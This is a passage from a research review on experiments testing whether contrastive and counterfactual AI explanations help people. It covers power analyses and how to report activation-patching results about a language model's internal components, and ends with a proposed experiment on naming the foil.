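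Feature attributions did not significantly improve acceptance, and they made students slightly slower when there was a conflict (p = 0.01). The bars may have drawn too much attention to the top skill. One participant took two courses in astronomy because its bar was nearly twice as long as the others. That choice was reasonable given the chart, but it is a poor one if those courses come late.

Two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points over reason codes (p < 0.0001). When only one of the two plans suited the timetable, students took fewer semesters with two counterfactuals (2.13) than with reason codes (2.34). Participants generally noticed which plan was quicker and chose it.

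But when neither plan suited the timetable, two counterfactuals were no better than one. Almost everyone took three semesters, and some participants wrote that they had no choice, although a quicker plan existed. Seeing two examples may have made participants think these were the only options. So offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, works well if one of them happens to suit the person.

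Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to the delays than to the acceptance rates, because they consider conflicting constraints more realistic. In the third experiment, that weighting is a matter of judgement. A student who will be evicted next semester needs the faster plan, even if it is less certain, but another might happily wait a semester for a better chance of acceptance.

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes. Those who preferred counterfactuals liked having exact numbers and clear instructions. But the researchers asked for this preference without showing a timetable, the constraint that made reason codes useful. Even so, participants had just completed tasks with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the one that had made their students slower.

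### How far the recourse results apply

The task was well suited to reason codes. Reason codes don't show how much a person has to improve, which is usually a serious weakness. If a lender tells an applicant only that her debt ratio matters most, she doesn't know whether to reduce it by 2 points or 20. In the experiments, though, every student needed at least three more stars and could take four courses, and the only drawback of extra courses was the time they took. So participants could recommend all four without knowing how far the student was from being accepted.

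The algorithm was also simple, in that more stars in any skill always helped and each star in a skill was worth the same amount. A ranking summarizes such a model well. It would work less well if experience stopped helping beyond a certain level, or if one skill mattered only in combination with another. A counterfactual would still describe a successful application in either case.

Finally, participants were planning for fictional students. Real applicants know more about their own circumstances and have more at stake, so they might be quicker to reject a plan that does not suit them, but stress might also make it harder for them to think of alternatives. The experiments show that counterfactuals can lead people to overlook better plans, but they did not measure how often this happens to people who have actually been rejected.

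One possible solution is to ask applicants what they can change. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an earlier tool, GAM Coach, which lets people limit each feature's values and say how hard that feature would be to change, then generates counterfactuals to match. In its user studies, people preferred personalised plans to the default ones, but the studies focused on opinions and did not compare counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation.

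Explanations could also give ranges, which improved understanding in the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues. A range leaves the applicant more room to find a plan that suits her, but that experiment did not ask people to plan around a constraint. Researchers could test whether ranges help with this by adding them to the internship task and checking whether people find the two-semester plan more often.

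## Why do the experiments fall short of the theory?

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations have helped people less often, and by smaller amounts, than researchers expected from Miller's argument. There are at least seven possible sources of the gap: the foils, the tasks, the explanations, the comparison groups, the readers, the sample sizes and the argument itself. Badly chosen foils and small samples probably account for much of it. But some experiments with good foils or adequate samples also had disappointing results, and several of these reasons for discounting disappointing results would apply to favourable ones too.

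### The algorithm chose the foil

Miller's argument concerns the alternative that the person asking has in mind, but most experiments never found out what that was. In the house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues showed people changes that would lower the AI's estimate by 50,000. Someone who thought the estimate was already too low learned nothing about why it was not higher. Searching the model for the nearest alternative can also miss the one the person has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians wanted to see how an AI's suggestion differed from the existing standard of care. That alternative comes from medical practice and may be far from the model's second choice.

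Their exercise experiment gives the best support for the idea that poorly chosen foils explain the shortfall. Predicted foils significantly improved learning compared with non-contrastive explanations, while random foils made little difference. But people who saw their own choice as the foil did not learn significantly more than the non-contrastive group, which is hard to explain if the right foil is what matters. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of own-choice foils runs from d = −0.08 to 0.40, so that effect could be as large as the effect of predicted foils (d = 0.35).

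Yin and Neubig's experiment is better evidence against this account. Its contrastive explanations always used the right foil, but accuracy was only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary attributions.

In the exercise experiment, only the own-choice group committed to an answer first, so annoyance at being corrected may have cancelled the advantage of a better foil. To test this, researchers could have everyone predict the model's output before seeing it. After a wrong prediction, some people would read why the model preferred its output to their answer, others why it preferred its output to a different alternative, and the rest a non-contrastive explanation of the same length. Everyone would then predict new outputs without explanations. If people's own answers still worked no better as foils than other alternatives, researchers could rule out the choice of foil as the reason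 the experiments fall short of the theory.

### Two outputs leave only one foil

If a lender can only approve or deny a loan, a feature attribution that explains a denial also explains why the loan wasn't approved, so a contrastive explanation may add very little. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart-home explanations with 17 participants, includes an extreme case. In one of its six scenes, nobody could have changed any of the relevant conditions, and the counterfactual and causal explanations differed only in wording.

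Many of the weak results come from tasks with two outputs, including the blood-alcohol app and Hase and Bansal's income predictions. The clearest benefit for learning came from a task with seven outputs. But the results were no more encouraging for the house-price model, which could give any price, or for the robot and drone in Winikoff's experiment, which had several possible actions.

Explanations can also have very different effects when there are only two outputs. In the internship experiments, the algorithm could only accept or reject a student, but people still made slower plans with a counterfactual than with reason codes when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Having only two outputs may therefore explain why naming the foil adds little, but not why a whole counterfactual would have no effect.

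A direct test would divide one model score into two, three or six categories for different participants. Everyone would see the same cases, with either contrastive or non-contrastive explanations. If having two outputs is the problem, the advantage of contrastive explanations should be close to zero with two categories and grow as categories are added. The analysis would need to correct for guessing, which is right half the time with two categories and a sixth of the time with six.

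### One counterfactual describes one point

A counterfactual describes only one other application to the loan applicant, but a test of understanding covers many. The loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues supports this account, since people understood the system better with ranges than with single values. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites another loan experiment, by Bove and colleagues, in which people understood better with several counterfactuals than with one. Röber and colleagues mention evidence that when people invent their own counterfactuals for images, they make broad, typical ones, but the smallest change to an input is often neither broad nor typical.

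However, people in these experiments usually saw far more than one counterfactual. If a model is linear, you can work out its whole decision boundary from as many boundary points as it has features, so the lender's formula needs two points and a model with ten features needs ten. The blood-alcohol app's formula had five features and was not linear, but the 40 counterfactuals participants saw during training still contained a lot of information about where the boundary lies. They judged only 63.6% of cases correctly. They may have had enough points but been unable to combine them.

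Ranges have not solved the problem either, since they did not significantly improve people's predictions of the AI in the house-price experiment.

Researchers could test this account by measuring how far each test case is from the nearest counterfactual the participant has seen. If single points don't generalise, people should predict well near those counterfactuals and no better than a control group far from them. If participants see ranges instead, accuracy should fall more slowly with distance. Existing data might be enough to run the test for single counterfactuals.

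### The groups had different amounts of information

Perhaps people do better with whichever explanation contains more information, and contrast has no effect of its own. The counterfactuals in the blood-alcohol experiment came with an extra example, and the control groups in Le and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the model's confidence. In both cases, the people with more information did better. In other studies, the alternative contained more information. For example, LIME showed weights for five features, and the "complete" explanations that people preferred in the survey by Ahn and colleagues gave every reason for a decision.

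Kölmel and colleagues noticed that people often learn more about a model from interactive explanations, so better understanding might come from the extra information rather than the interaction. So they tried to keep the information equal when comparing interactive and static interfaces.

Their 64 participants were students in technical subjects. They had 30 minutes to work out how a random forest sorted cases into two classes. Each case had five features, labelled only A to E so that people could not rely on what they already knew, and only A, B and C affected the outcome. Participants chose from ten cases and could request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. The three groups used different interfaces:

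- **Fixed.** The program always used the same settings to generate counterfactuals.
- **Randomised.** For each set, the program randomly chose which features to exclude and how readily it would change the others.
- **User-controlled.** Participants chose these settings themselves with sliders.

Afterwards, participants identified the features that mattered, predicted the classes of new cases and judged which change would reverse a decision.

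| Interface | Objective understanding (out of 10) | Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.73 | 4.27 | 9.27 |
| Randomised | 7.67 | 3.52 | 7.90 |
| User-controlled | 7.43 | 3.05 | 12.76 |

Objective understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. People who controlled the settings were more frustrated than people in either of the other groups, and they rated their own understanding significantly lower than the fixed group did.

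People could request roughly the same information with each interface, but they did not look at the same amount. Judging by the activity logs, they requested about 30 sets each with the fixed interface and more than 70 with either of the others. Seeing over twice as many counterfactuals did not noticeably improve their understanding. This is weak evidence against the idea that more information produces better results, because with about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. The available information was not strictly equal either, because the fixed interface could never show what happened when a feature was excluded.

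More importantly for Miller's theory, all three groups saw counterfactuals, so the experiment tested only whether control over the settings helps. Testing whether contrast helps would require a similar design with a group that sees non-contrastive explanations.

Two earlier experiments come closer to separating the effect of contrast from the effect of extra information. In the exercise experiment, the random-foil group read about two exercises per case but learned little more than people who read about only one. Yin and Neubig gave people contrastive and ordinary attributions in the same format, and the contrastive ones had a small advantage. Together, these results suggest that extra information does not fully explain the benefit of contrastive explanations.

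In a stricter experiment, researchers would pair each person in a counterfactual group with someone in a control group who sees the same facts. One person might read, "John was over the limit with 4 units, but would have been under it with 3." The other would read about two otherwise identical people, one who drank 4 units and was over the limit and one who drank 3 and was under it. Any difference in what they learned would then come from the counterfactual comparison.

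### People misread what an explanation leaves out

A true counterfactual may still lead people to a false conclusion. Someone who is told that lower glucose and a lower body mass index would have changed a medical prediction may infer that these are the two most important features, which the counterfactual does not show. They could then ignore another feature, such as age, when predicting the next case.

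In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often people draw such conclusions. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for about half the participants and a decision tree for the rest. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained ("explicated" information) and another about something it left out ("unspecified" information). They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always correct for unspecified information.

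The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Explanation | Explicated information | Unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two features affect the prediction | 85 | About 24 |
| Overall importance of each feature | 68 | About 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50 | About 27 |

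Most people over-interpreted every kind of explanation. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so even the 39% correct for counterfactuals is not much better. This supports the idea that people misread what explanations leave out.

But the differences between explanations are evidence against over-interpretation as a reason for counterfactuals' poor results. People misread counterfactuals significantly less often than the other three kinds of explanation. The fairest comparison is with the two-feature chart, because both came with the same unspecified statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in the person's result. If over-interpretation were the main problem, counterfactuals should do better than feature importance in tests of understanding.

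Uncertainty about what the counterfactuals meant could also explain the figures. In one counterfactual for the logistic regression, a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have changed the prediction to low risk. To test explicated information, Xuan and colleagues asked some people whether the result would have stayed the same with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35. The intended answer was "true", but this follows only if no smaller change would have worked, and their method looked for realistic, achievable changes, which are not always the smallest. A cautious reader could reasonably answer "cannot infer" both to this statement and to the one testing unspecified information. She would lose a mark on the first and gain one on the second, which is the pattern in the table. Counterfactuals may therefore be somewhat easier to understand than 53% suggests, and their advantage on unspecified information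 may partly reflect this uncertainty.

People can also over-interpret a counterfactual by treating a fact about the model as a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn tested this with an AI that predicted whether someone called Tom earned at least £30,000. Some people saw counterfactuals for nine features, including that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Compared with people who saw only the AI's prediction, they were more willing to recommend that Tom make these changes to increase his salary (p < 0.001). They did not consider the features significantly better predictors of salary, so the counterfactuals seem to have affected their beliefs about causes in particular.

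This first experiment had only 93 participants, and Tešić and Hahn call it underpowered, but they found the same effect in a second experiment with 271 people. Some of them also read a short note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the features may not cause higher salaries. The note significantly reduced their willingness to recommend the changes (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who saw no counterfactuals. Neither experiment included feature attributions, so we don't know whether those would have misled people as much.

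Researchers could use a similar note to test whether misreading explains the poor results of counterfactuals in tests of understanding. They would give people either counterfactuals or feature attributions, and tell half of each group what the explanation does not show. For counterfactuals, the note might say that features that stay the same can still be important. If misreading explains the poor results, the note should improve people's predictions, and more so for counterfactuals than for attributions.

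### The samples were too small

Many null results come from experiments that would probably have missed a modest benefit. The earlier power formula gives the smallest effect an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. The third column shows the chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, which was the advantage of predicted foils in the exercise experiment.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest effect with 80% power | Power for d = 0.35 |
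|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | About 35 | 0.67 | About 30% |
| Röber and colleagues | About 59 | 0.52 | Just under 50% |

If the true effect were 0.35, Winikoff's experiment would fail to detect it about seven times in ten, and the house-price experiment about half the time. The effect would be smaller still if only some people benefited. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who scored high on willingness to consider opposing views got 52% of the final test right after learning with predicted foils, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

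These calculations treat each person as having a single score. Röber and colleagues' participants each predicted the AI's decisions for 20 houses, and averaging several answers reduces random error. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variance in single answers. The variance of a person's average over 20 houses would then be 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 times that of a single answer, and the standard deviation would be about half as large. The experiment could then detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations of a single answer, though this is still about 0.5 standard deviations of people's averages. Recruiting more people would let the experiment detect smaller differences, but adding more houses would not help much because it does not reduce the differences between people.

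The direction of the results also gives this account some support. Contrastive or counterfactual explanations did slightly better than the non-contrastive alternative in the experiments on blood alcohol, bird species and GPT-2, as we would expect if the true effect were small and positive. But a small sample doesn't explain the result of Lim and colleagues' experiment with more than 200 people, in which "why not" explanations led to *less* understanding than "why" explanations.

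Sample size does not explain Winikoff's results on preference either. All 104 participants compared contrastive and full explanations side by side, which was enough to detect an effect of about 0.27. Participants significantly preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others.

To settle this, researchers need to decide in advance what benefit would be too small to matter. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 525 people per group to show that the effect is smaller. This assumes that the true effect is zero and that they want an 80% chance of the whole 95% confidence interval falling between −0.2 and 0.2. Buçinca and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments in this literature, and they planned for at least 548 people in total, or about 110 in each of five groups.

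### The theory was about questions

Miller drew mainly on research into how people ask one another for explanations and give them. We can know what someone is asking without knowing whether the answer will improve her performance on a different task. If a lender tells an applicant exactly why it denied her loan application instead of referring it, it has answered her question, but she may still be unable to predict what will happen to someone else's application.

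Researchers predict the benefits of contrastive explanations from the kinds of questions people ask, and Winikoff's hypotheses are an example. People tend to ask contrastive questions, and contrastive answers are shorter and more focused, so people should prefer them, rate them more highly, trust the system more and feel that they understand it better. Each of these predictions could fail even if people do ask contrastive questions, and several did.

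Winikoff also describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. People who saw contrastive explanations did not understand the cars significantly better than people who saw "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That decision may depend on what the car could have done instead, which a contrastive explanation addresses.

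The theory did sometimes imply better performance. Lipton's example of the smoking car is about finding the part that needs repair. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand decisions and change them. Buçinca and colleagues used Miller's theory to predict that contrastive explanations would improve learning, and explanations with predicted foils did improve it.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by letting people ask their own questions about a model's output and randomly giving them contrastive or non-contrastive answers. They could then test how well people understood what they had asked about and how well they predicted the model's output on new cases. If contrastive answers improved only the first score, they would be good answers to people's questions, but most experiments would not have measured that benefit.

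### Which claim do the null results count against?

The argument from the social sciences combined three claims: (a) why-questions imply a foil, (b) people prefer contrastive answers, and (c) contrastive answers improve understanding and decisions.

Null results on performance aren't evidence for or against (a), because someone can ask "why this rather than that?" and learn nothing useful from the reply. They are only weak evidence about (b), since people often like explanations that don't help them. The evidence against (b) comes from the preference studies, where people often chose fuller explanations.

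The null results do bear on (c), because they make it doubtful that contrastive and counterfactual explanations generally improve performance more than a good non-contrastive explanation does. They do not rule out modest benefits, or larger ones in particular situations.

Defenders of (c) can reply that few experiments asked people what foil they had in mind. An explanation that doesn't address a person's question is a poor test of whether answering that question would help. This reply is strong, but if Miller's theory applies only to the foil a person actually has in mind, the theory gives developers little reason to expect good results from methods that simply search for the nearest input with a different output.

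Critics can answer that a claim predicts nothing if every null result is explained away. The same excuses also have to apply to positive results. If experiments with two outputs are unfair tests, the successes with the blood-alcohol app and the chest X-rays don't count either. If unequal information disqualifies an experiment, the large effects that Le and colleagues found must also be discounted.

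The critics are right about the general version of (c). Defenders can still keep a narrower version if they commit to predictions that could be wrong. They could predict that a person's own foil will work better than someone else's, and that the benefit will be greatest when the output surprises her. The exercise experiment did not support the first prediction. People learned no more from a foil they chose than from a predicted one, though having to commit to an answer first may have held them back.

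## What do the studies imply for presenting findings about a model's internal mechanisms?

When researchers report that part of a network affects its output, they should name the input and the alternative output they used for comparison, because a different choice can give a different result. This recommendation is based mostly on how the methods work. It is hard to find an experiment that tested whether people understand such findings better when the wording names the alternative output. In the closest experiment, pictures of what a unit in a vision network responds to raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

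### Activation patching compares two inputs and two outputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. In activation patching, one of its main methods, researchers run the model on one input and save its internal activations. They then run it on a similar input, replace a chosen activation with the saved one, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

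*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used such interventions to study how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence. It explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and scores "Mary" 3.0 higher than "John" as the next word. For the comparison input, we change the giver to Mary, and the difference becomes −3.0. We then run the comparison input again with one component's activation copied from the original run.

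| Run | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (John gives the drink) | 15.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison (Mary gives the drink) | 12.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Comparison, with one component patched | 13.5 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The patch moved the difference from −3.0 to 1.5, out of a possible move from −3.0 to 3.0:

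share restored = (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%

This result is already contrastive because it concerns why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" when John gives the drink rather than Mary. Patching also works much like Lipton's difference condition, which rules out causes that both cases share. If a component has the same activation in both runs, patching it doesn't change the output, however much the output depends on that component.

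### What "this component matters" leaves out

A researcher who summarises the result as "this component matters for predicting 'Mary'" leaves out the foil. If we use "the" as the foil instead of "John", the same patch restores only (3.5 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 50% of the preference. The patch lowered "John" to its original score but raised "Mary" only halfway, and the drop in "John" does not count when the foil is "the". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual scores because a patch that simply damages the model can also lower the wrong answer's score and look like a success.

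Why the model chose "Mary" rather than "the" is also a different question. Part of the answer is that the model predicts a name after "gave a drink to". Some component may contribute to that prediction, but a name comes next in both sentences, so the component's activation would be about the same in both runs. Patching it would restore about 0% of the preference with either foil. To find it, we need a comparison input after which the model predicts "the".

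The summary leaves out the comparison input too. The first two comparisons below are adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Comparison input | Likely next word | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to | John | The recipient's name and place in the sentence |
| John and Mary went to the store; Mary gave a drink to | John | The recipient's name only |
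| Mary and John went to the store; John drove straight back to | the | Whether a name comes next |

Our 75% came from the first comparison, so we cannot tell whether the component carries the name "Mary" or just the fact that the recipient was mentioned first. In the second comparison, the recipient is again mentioned first, so the patch will have no effect if the component carries only that fact. If it carries the name, the patch should still push the model towards "Mary".

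The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the original run into the comparison run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the preference. Copying from the comparison run into the original run tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep the preference. The two tests can give different results when either of two components can produce the preference alone. Restoring one brings the preference back, but disrupting one has no effect because the other takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda note that GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind for the Mary and John task.

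Finally, readers can easily mistake "75%" for the component's share of the credit. Several components could each restore 75%, because patching one also changes what later components receive. The figure also depends on the scale. If we used probabilities and considered only the two names, "Mary" would have 95% in the original run, 5% in the comparison run and 82% after the patch, so the same patch would have restored 85% of the preference.

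### Can people predict an intervention on a unit?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing whether people can use this kind of finding. It studied feature visualisations, which are artificial images optimised to activate one unit of a vision network as strongly as possible. Supporters believed these images isolate the features that cause a unit to respond, whereas photographs also contain things that often appear alongside those features.

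If that is right, feature visualisations should help people predict how altering an image changes a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They were asked to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. The study had five groups of 50 people, recruited online. Four groups also saw nine reference images, and the fifth saw none.

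| Reference images | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the key area | 66–67 |
| None | 60 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Every type of reference image helped, but feature visualisations had no significant advantage over photographs. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 points per group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Even without reference images, people could do fairly well by assuming that the unit responded to the main object in the photograph. That rule was right 63% of the time when Zimmermann and colleagues applied it themselves.

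This test is closer to activation patching than most, because participants had to predict the effect of an intervention they had not seen. But the intervention changed the input rather than the inside of the network, and participants predicted the activity of one unit rather than the model's output. None of the groups saw the results of earlier interventions. Someone who had seen how covering the dog's head affected the unit in three other photographs might have done much better than someone who had only seen images that strongly activate the unit.

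A follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. The task was easier and did not involve an intervention. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the reference images were photographs, they were right about 80% of the time. Feature visualisations helped less in every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

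The test photographs were the most extreme in the data set. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. People had learned what the unit responds to most, but much less about how it usually behaves. All participants saw strongly and weakly activating references together, so the study does not show whether the contrast between them helped.

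### Studies of newer methods

Since 2023, much of the work on language models' internal mechanisms has used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then describe each feature in words, often with the help of a language model.

People usually take part in this research as raters. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers helped score descriptions of neurons. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) had 15 people check concept labels and 6 check interpretations of internal components. *ConceptViz* (2025) asked 12 computer science students how useful they found a tool for exploring features. These studies can show that a label seems right or that a tool is pleasant to use, but not that either helps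 people predict the model better.

A language model often replaces the human rater. One common score, used in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts will activate that feature. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), human judgement is often the gold standard, but collecting it is too slow for automated research. As with counterfactuals, the computed measures may not agree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures of how interpretable features are in vision models correlated neither with one another nor with an automated score of this kind, which they validated in a user study.

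Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested how the wording of a feature description affects understanding. An ordinary description might say that a feature responds to "color", which leaves a reader unsure whether it also responds to "colors" or "red". Their structured descriptions specify whether a feature responds only to the exact word, to any form of it, or to names of colours. These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use ordinary language. Boggust and colleagues cite Miller in favour of brevity and report that the structured descriptions helped people form accurate mental models of features.

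These descriptions tell readers more clearly which inputs will *not* activate a feature, though they are not contrastive explanations. This clarity could be why they helped, but so could their shorter length or fixed format.

### Lay people using activation patching

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people with no formal background in AI run activation patching themselves. The user enters two similar prompts, such as one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one asking the same about the Colosseum. For each prompt, the screen shows a grid of words that roughly indicate the model's state at each layer. The user patches the model by dragging a cell from one grid to the other, which may change its answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

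Thirty-two people used PatchLens, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson on how language models are built. On a 13-question test afterwards, the PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and the other group 8.66. The difference was not significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The questions covered general facts about language models, such as whether a confident answer is always correct, and none required predicting the result of a new patch.

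PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they answered fewer questions correctly. Participants also rated whether they could explain why a model gave one response "rather than a different one". This rating rose for more PatchLens users than other participants, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study didn't test whether they could give such an explanation.

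Lay people seem to find it hard to choose a good comparison. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students explore a model's internal states. The students had little trouble asking questions and writing single prompts, but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. One ran so many variations that they produced too many graphs to read. In the later study, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote prompts from scratch, often by putting new content into patterns from the tutorial. People may therefore be able to vary a comparison someone else has set up, even if they could not have designed it.

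### How to present a finding

The recommendations below are inferences. Most of the evidence comes from explanations of inputs and outputs, and nobody seems to have tested these recommendations on patching results.

**Researchers should state the foil and the comparison input.** Instead of "this component matters for predicting 'Mary'", a researcher could write, "When Mary gives the drink, copying in this component's activation from the sentence where John gives it restores 75% of the model's preference for 'Mary' over 'John'." This is longer, but it describes what the researcher measured. There is some empirical reason to name the foil, because changing the foil species often changed which part of a bird photograph Goyal and colleagues' method picked out. Xuan and colleagues found that people readily draw conclusions about things an explanation leaves out, so readers may well assume that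 "matters" applies to every foil. But we should not expect naming the foil to help readers much, since contrastive attributions had only a small advantage in Yin and Neubig's experiment.

**Findings should be presented with several contrasts that differ from each other.** People who learned about a vision unit from extreme examples did much worse on slightly less extreme ones, and readers who see a single patch may generalise just as badly. For the Mary and John sentence, three comparisons would be enough to separate the recipient's name, the recipient's position and the expectation of a name. Showing dozens is unlikely to be better, because people in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment who requested over twice as many counterfactuals understood the model no better.

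At least one of the contrasts should be a patch that had no effect. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher can learn from such a result, but a learner cannot tell it apart from a bad prompt or a broken tool. The writer should explain what the result rules out. For example, if the patch has no effect when the recipient's position stays the same, that is evidence that the component does not carry the name.

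**Researchers should test people's predictions rather than their satisfaction.** People in the car experiment by Amitai and colleagues rated their satisfaction highest when they had the least information, and PatchLens users' ratings of their understanding did not match the difference in test scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, recommends showing people explanations of a model's components, asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their predictions with those of a group that sees no explanation.

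Those new inputs should include some that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and Zhang, 2026) tested circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. On the Mary and John task, several circuits for GPT-2 small gave the same answer as the full model on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on no more than 41.7% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), so even a reader who understood such a circuit perfectly would predict the model's answers poorly on the other 20%.

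### Researchers and lay users

Researchers and lay users need different things from a patching result. A researcher may want to reproduce it or decide which component to patch next, so she needs the layer, the text position, the direction of the patch and the score for each word. If she has both sentences, she can also work out what the comparison controls for.

A lay user is more likely to ask about the output. Someone who wonders why a chatbot named one person rather than another gains little from a component's number. A useful answer might be that the model based its choice on who was mentioned first, and that reversing the names would change its answer. This is a claim about inputs and outputs, so the user can check it by typing a new sentence. A single patch isn't enough to support the claim, so the researcher should first try several such sentences.

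Expertise does not guarantee better predictions. Two of the designers of the 2021 experiment on feature visualisations took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. But the task needed no technical knowledge, and two people are a tiny sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, or the reverse. Results from one group may therefore not apply to the other.

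### An experiment on naming the foil

A fairly simple experiment could test whether wording matters. Researchers would patch a dozen components of a small language model, using several comparison inputs and foils for each. They should choose a task that nobody has published on, since experts might remember the Mary and John results. They would run every patch in advance so that each test question has a known answer.

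The participants would be people who have run patching experiments and members of the public who have not. Everyone would get the same short lesson. For each component, they would then see both input sentences and a table of scores like the one above, followed by one of two sentences:

- **Without the foil:** "The patch restored 75% of the model's preference for 'Mary'."
- **With the foil:** "The patch restored 75% of the model's preference for 'Mary' over 'John'."

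The table gives both groups the same data, so unequal information could not explain a difference between them. The extra words would only show readers which two columns the 75% came from.

Participants would then lose access to the table and sentence and predict what percentage of the preference each of three new patches of the same component would restore. All three patches would use new names. One would otherwise repeat the comparison participants had seen, the second would also change the foil to "the", and the third would also change the comparison input by reversing the order of the names. The score would be the average distance between the predicted and actual percentages.

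If naming the foil helps people understand what the patch measured, it should help most when the foil changes, because people who never noticed the foil will tend to answer 75% again. But the wording could just make people more cautious, so they predict smaller effects in every case. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers should choose components so that changing the foil greatly reduces the effect in half the cases and leaves it about the same in the other half. If people were just more cautious, their predictions would improve in the first half and worsen in the second.

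By the earlier power formula, detecting an effect of d = 0.35 would take about 128 people per wording, or 256 members of the public. It would be hard to recruit that many interpretability researchers. With 64 researchers per wording, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger. If the foil's effect differed by 0.35 between the two populations, detecting that difference would take about 256 people for each combination of population and wording, including 512 researchers. It would be more realistic to analyse the two populations separately and treat any comparison between them as exploratory.
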